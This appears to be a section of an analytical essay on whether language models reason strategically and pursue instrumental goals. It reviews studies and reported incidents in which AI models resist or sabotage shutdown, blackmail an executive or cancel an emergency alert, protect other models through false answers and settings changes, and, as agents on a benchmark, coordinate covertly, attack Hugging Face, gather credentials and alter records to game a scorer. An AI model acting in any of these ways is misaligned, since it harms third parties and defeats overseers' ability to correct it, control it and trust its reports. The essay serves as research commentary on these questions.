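The prompt for this game told the models to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out a calculation first. The tests of planning depth showed that language models can follow a path through many more steps when they write the steps down. A stronger model with space to reason might close much of the gap, and the results for these three models don't show how large the gap is for today's best systems.

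Payne collected about 780,000 words of reasoning from the models in his study, and some of it did not match what they did. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. A person might do the same, but if a model's words and choices don't always match, reasoning that reads like a human strategist's is weak evidence that the model reached its decision as that strategist would.

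### How to separate reasoning from recall

Training text can make a language model look like a human strategist in at least three ways. The model may have memorised the solution to a game. It may have learned a general principle, such as the value of keeping threats credible, and apply it correctly to a new case. Or it may imitate how a certain kind of person talks and acts, even when this does not help it win. Applying a general principle is a real strategic skill, even though the model learned the principle from people. Memorised answers and imitation are likely to fail when the game changes.

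New games such as those in *GENSTRAT* rule out most memorised solutions, but as Shadarevian and colleagues point out, models can still draw on general strategic knowledge from training, which the tournament was designed to measure. The rankings from the betting games also held in a board game, a market and a negotiation, so the skill is not confined to one kind of game. But all of these games had rules written in English and a stated objective, so none tested whether a model would find its own reasons to seek an advantage.

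Changing the wording while keeping the payoffs fixed helps to detect imitation. Sobotka and colleagues presented their simple game as a financial decision, relabelled the actions, and found the same weaknesses. A version of Payne's game could replace nuclear weapons and superpowers with invented terms. If the models then escalated much less, the Cold War setting would explain a large part of their behaviour.

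To test whether models respond to incentives, researchers could make the opposite change, keeping every word of Payne's scenarios but giving territory to the side that took the less extreme action. A model working out the consequences of its moves should learn to hold back after a few turns, while one acting out a nuclear crisis might continue to escalate. People should play both versions too, with the same instructions and the same record of past turns. If people and models changed their play in the same way, that would be much better evidence of similar reasoning than a single game in which both escalated.

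None of these designs removes human writing from the models' training. A researcher could train two models on the same text, but remove everything about games and military strategy from one model's copy, and then have both learn a new game by playing it. That would be expensive, and it would be hard to find every relevant passage because people also write about threats, bargains and bluffs in novels, court reports and advice columns.

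## Whether AI systems pursue the predicted instrumental goals

Some experiments, unlike the strategic games, test which subgoals a language model adopts on its own. Researchers give a model an ordinary task, then let it discover that someone is about to switch it off or replace it. Many models have tried to prevent this, and researchers disagree about why.

### What would count as evidence

Suppose a model is solving a list of maths problems when it learns that its machine will soon shut down, and it disables the shutdown. If it did this to finish the list, it should allow a shutdown that comes after the list is finished. For this to count as convergence, models with quite different tasks should behave the same way.

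There are at least three other explanations. The instructions may not make clear to the model whether its user cares more about the problems or the shutdown, in which case clearer instructions should change its behavior. The model may be imitating stories in which machines resist being shut down, in which case dramatic wording should affect its behavior even when staying on is useless. Or training may have rewarded it so often for getting past obstacles that it now does so whether or not this is useful.

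### Two reports from October 2026

According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut it down. The model considered setting up an external job to restart itself but dropped the idea. Instead, it saved handoff notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new environment.

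These steps would all have helped the model continue the researcher's work, and a conscientious human assistant might have done much the same. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this was not yet misalignment, but that a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. A single episode can't show whether the model would have made the same preparations with no work left to do.

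*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed one model through its training and tested it on InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that He and colleagues introduced in 2025. The benchmark's 76 tasks cover six kinds of model behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for reasoning of this kind. The benchmark result is the share of answers that score at least 0.5.

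The model was OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies saved at many stages of training. It first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Its rate on InstrumentalEval was 25.0% after the first stage and 38.2% after the second. The rate rose to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In preliminary results for a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5% after the first stage to 22.4% at the end.

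The rate did not keep rising, which is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily teaches models that survival and deception are useful. But this kind of training typically uses math or programming problems, where a model gains nothing by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. The result doesn't show what a model would learn from long tasks in which doing so helped.

The peak is also uncertain. When Alparslan and colleagues had a second model judge the answers from that stage, the two judges agreed on only 55% of them. Unrelated verdicts would have matched about half the time. Agreement rose to 88% for the final model, but a second judge that flagged no answers would have agreed just as often. InstrumentalEval measures what a model writes about a situation, so it can't show what the model would do in one.

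### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems on a simulated computer. Each model ran a command to get the next problem, and partway through it learned that running the command again would shut down the machine. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

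When the user's message also told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5. Grok 4 responded less predictably. The table combines Thorstad's figures with two from News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*, which cover the runs with no instruction and those with the instruction in the system prompt. A system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions, which normally take priority over a user's message.

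| What Grok 4's instructions said about shutdown | Runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% |
| Allow it | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the current task | 67% |
| Allow it as a priority over any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow it, with the instruction in the system prompt | 97% |

The last row is hard to explain by either ambiguity or a wish to survive. Moving an instruction to a place with more authority shouldn't make it less clear, and a model that wanted to survive would have no obvious reason to care where the instruction appeared. Thorstad notes that most of the difficulty came from this one model, and that the task involved no significant harm. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

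### What clearer instructions changed

In a 2025 reanalysis, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind researchers built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times with each set of instructions. They counted the model as complying only if its next action triggered the shutdown. If it first looked around or tried to save its answers, they counted that as a failure.

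Gemini complied with shutdown 7% of the time when it had no advance warning, and 84% of the time when the instructions said that a shutdown might come and that Gemini must allow it. The researchers then added that shutdown took priority over everything else and that the model should trigger it by asking for the next problem. With these instructions, Gemini complied every time, even when told that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with these instructions.

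The researchers also delayed the shutdown until the model had submitted its answers. All three models then complied every time, even with the original, less clear instructions.

Gemini's written reasoning fits this pattern. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning mentioned needing to finish the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared Gemini to an escape room player who is told that taking the key will end the game early and assumes the announcement is another puzzle.

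BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, published a small replication using Palisade's code. o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs with DeepMind's. The true rate with DeepMind's instructions could still be as high as about 3%, but the results confirm that the wording made a large difference.

### Palisade's answer

Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions and found that some models still resisted shutdown. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports Palisade's view that survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions "can't be the whole explanation". When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's. The two teams therefore disagree more about how to interpret the models' behaviour than about what the models did.

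TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that Palisade also found models resisted shutdown more often when they were told they would never run again. One possible explanation is that a permanent shutdown would end the task for good, while a temporary one might only delay it. Another is that "you will never run again" sounds like a line from a film and could prompt a model to act out the rest of the scene.

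Palisade also suggests that the behaviour comes from training. Chin (2026) explains in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming mainly rewards the correct final answer. A model may therefore learn to work around obstacles, including instructions. On this view, Grok 4 may have disabled the shutdown script for the same reason it would have fixed a broken program. To test this, researchers could replace the shutdown with an obstacle that leaves the model running, such as a script that deletes the remaining problems. If models sabotaged both scripts equally often, survival would probably not be the reason.

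Readers of DeepMind's post debated whether its results count against instrumental convergence. One argued that the models had followed the logic of instrumental convergence but gave even more weight to explicit instructions. A researcher replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the model from doing its current task. In the general kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whatever its task. He thought the narrow kind explained all the results.

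Omohundro and Bostrom predicted the narrow kind of self-protection, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interfere with its task. A model that protected itself whatever its task would be closer to having survival as a final goal. Ambiguous instructions can also contribute to instrumental reasoning, since they may leave a model thinking that its main job is to finish the problems, and it then works out that a shutdown would prevent this. The models always complied after submitting their answers, which is evidence against a drive to survive but is what we would expect if they were reasoning instrumentally.

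The distinction still matters in practice. The researcher argued that if models take their goals from their instructions, developers can write limits into those instructions. His critic doubted that developers could list every harmful shortcut in advance, especially once models had trained on longer tasks. The critic added that a model that worked out in each new session that survival was useful would be about as dangerous as one with a lasting drive to survive.

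### Blackmail, and what reduced it

In Anthropic's agentic misalignment study (2025), as Chin describes it, sixteen models from several companies each did office work for a fictional business and could read its email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive would shut it down later that day and that he was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the model to reach its goal. Most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar.

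News Ghana reports that Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an affair in about 84% of runs of a scenario like this. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a room running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. The models cancelled it in about 60% of runs on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 94%.

Ambiguous instructions are a weaker explanation for the blackmail than for the resistance in the shutdown tests. Explicitly instructing models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but did not stop it. Claude was also much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation in its reasoning as real rather than as a test, which counts against the view that it was only playing along. But instrumental reasoning may not explain everything. A commenter on DeepMind's post pointed out that models in Anthropic's study seemed to resist even when they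 had no specific goal, and so had no assigned task that surviving would help them complete.

A follow-up from Anthropic in May 2026 provides some evidence for imitation. According to Chin, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after the company trained Claude on explanations of safety principles and on fiction about well-behaved AI systems. Such a drop would be expected if Claude had learned its behaviour from text, since the scenario had not changed. However, the principles may have contributed more to the drop than the stories did. The training may also have given Claude a new goal that outweighed the benefits of blackmail, in which case it could still have been reasoning about means and ends.

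Recent Claude models almost never resort to blackmail in the original test, though some may recognise the scenario because it has been so widely publicised. Anthropic has found other misconduct in models acting as agents, including tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin concludes that the same motive reappears in other forms, but helping with fraud does not obviously protect a model or its goals.

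An April 2026 study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz is even harder to explain as instrumental reasoning. *AI agenti nisu neutralni*, an article on the Croatian news site tportal, reports that the study gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, routine tasks such as deleting files or rating another model's work. Completing the task would shut the other model down. All seven often protected it, though nobody had asked them to. Some gave false answers or changed the system's settings, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly on ethical grounds.

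Protecting the other model did not help with the assigned task. The models did it more often when they had a good relationship with the other model, as loyal colleagues might, but they also did it when they had no history with it. This suggests that they were imitating human loyalty, or had a general habit of avoiding harm, more than that they were calculating how to reach a goal.

### The lesson of the ape-language studies

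Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn that research of this kind is repeating a mistake from the 1960s and 1970s, when several psychologists thought they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The excitement faded after Herbert Terrace recorded and analysed every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

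Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see similar faults in studies of AI "scheming". They say many studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack proper control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models as if they had human beliefs and desires. For example, one study of whether models cheat at chess defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which might only have been bad ones.

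They criticize the shutdown tests for giving the model two conflicting instructions, so that it has to disobey one of them. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver in the same way if it learned that another was better, and this would alarm no one. They make a related criticism of the blackmail scenario, which put strong pressure on the model and left it few alternatives. They add that an actor who plays a gangster convincingly does not reveal what he would do offstage.

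The dessert comparison is incomplete, since a model that disables a script has done more than waver. But Summerfield and colleagues were right to demand controls, and their demand applies to some earlier results. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the model tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of runs when instructed to pursue its goal strongly, and in under 1% without that instruction. DeepMind's test, which placed the shutdown after the task, is the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues wanted, and it changed how one should read Palisade's results. Nobody has yet published equally thorough controls for the blackmail scenarios.

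### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack were after

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had designed the situation to tempt them into it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into test software through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

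Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. They soon found a shortcut to the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would fail any agent that had not used the intended method. OpenAI had not included that check. The agents spent days looking for a way to make cheating look legitimate, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some had other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining credentials that the group could share.

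The agents gathered credentials and computing infrastructure and tried to alter the records of what they had done, but mostly to pass a test. This looks much more like a means to one narrow goal than a general drive for power. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though people could have stopped them. An agent that wanted lasting power would have had at least as much reason to hide from OpenAI's staff as from a scorer.

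The agents' goal was narrow, but their behaviour was still harmful. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain little of their behaviour. The incident is good evidence that current systems can go from a modest goal to acquiring resources that nobody offered them, as Bostrom expected.

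The attack is weaker evidence that systems with *different* goals converge on the same means. All the agents were working on the same benchmark, and about 95% of those in the attack were copies of one internal research model. They read each other's messages and took assignments from each other. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board at the time joined the attack, but these were not hundreds of independent decisions.

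The agents also did not put their own survival first. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, to gain information for the others. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing its own task, and an experiment that ended its run would raise the chances of 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. The experiment would reduce the agent's own expected passes by 0.01 and increase the others' combined total by 0.3. An agent that cared only about its own score should refuse, but one that valued another agent's pass a tenth as much as its own should accept, since a tenth of 0.3 is more than 0.01.

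Recruiters looked for agents that had little of their budget left, or told agents that they had already ruined their own chances, so that they had less to lose by volunteering. An agent pursuing only its own score would still have gained nothing by volunteering. METR describes the agents as generally inclined to help their "peers", similar to the models that protected each other in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study.

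Habits from training may explain part of this. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and if this helped them earn rewards, they would have learned to do it again. The agents were also very careful about the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that the scorer might read their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned this too, because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning. A reader of one investigator's essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence offered a similar explanation, that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task. Hundreds of agents spent days on a check that didn't exist, which is fairly close to the obsessive recounting of paperclips that AI Frontiers had, in 2025, found hard to imagine GPT-5 doing.

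METR's conclusions about motive depend on more text than its three investigators could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable to the agents. They also could not rerun the main model to see what it would do in other circumstances.

The clearest sign of a narrow goal would have been the agents stopping once they found a general way around the scorer. But METR found no sign that they had discovered one by 13 July, the end of the period it examined. OpenAI says the agents compromised more of its own systems after that date, but METR did not investigate why.
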